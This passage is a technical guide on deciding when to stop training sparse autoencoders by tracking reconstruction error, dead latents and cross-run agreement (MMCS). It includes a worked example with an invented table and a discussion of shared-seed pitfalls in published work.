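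1. Train two autoencoders on the same data with different random starting weights. Song and colleagues found two or three runs enough for a stable average.
2. Save a checkpoint each time the number of training tokens doubles. Agreement can rise so slowly that it looks flat over a few thousand steps.
3. At each checkpoint, record the held-out reconstruction error, the dead fraction over a fixed window of tokens, and MMCS in both directions. Leave dead latents out of MMCS and note the random level.
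4. Ignore agreement until resampling has ended and the sparsity settings have reached their final values. Keep the learning rate constant during the test, because a rate near zero makes any dictionary look settled.
5. Stop when, over the latest doubling, the error fell by less than 1%, the dead fraction changed by less than one percentage point, and MMCS changed by less than 0.01. Then run the final learning-rate decay.

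The runs being compared need to start from different weights. According to Paulo and Belrose, every autoencoder in Google's Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, which can make dictionaries look more alike than they would if the runs were independent. The data experiment by Ghosh and colleagues may have a similar problem. In two of their three published examples, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently. Their figure of 29% matched latents at 50 million tokens may therefore be higher than independent runs would produce.

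Here is an invented pair of runs with 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, where the random level is 0.14. The last resampling was at 240 million tokens.

| Tokens | Error | Dead fraction | MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 0.150 | 4.0% | 0.74 |
| 500 million | 0.121 | 3.1% | 0.52 |
| 1 billion | 0.120 | 2.9% | 0.63 |
| 2 billion | 0.1195 | 2.8% | 0.69 |
| 4 billion | 0.1192 | 2.8% | 0.695 |

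The score of 0.74 came too soon after resampling to count. At 1 billion tokens, the error and the dead fraction have both leveled off, but agreement has risen by 0.11 since the previous checkpoint. All three conditions hold only at 4 billion tokens.

Someone who needs only accurate reconstructions could have stopped at 1 billion tokens and skipped the second run. If agreement levels off near the random level, more training is unlikely to help, and a smaller dictionary or a lower k is worth trying. If agreement falls steadily while the error stays flat, the earlier checkpoint may be the better dictionary. If the dead fraction is rising, or the error rises and stays higher, the cause needs to be diagnosed before deciding whether to stop.

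Meeting the rule does not make every latent reproducible. Before basing a claim on one latent, it is worth checking that the other run contains a latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and that both fire on similar text. A latent that recurs in only half of runs has an even chance of passing the cosine check against a single other run, so it is worth training a few more runs for an important claim.
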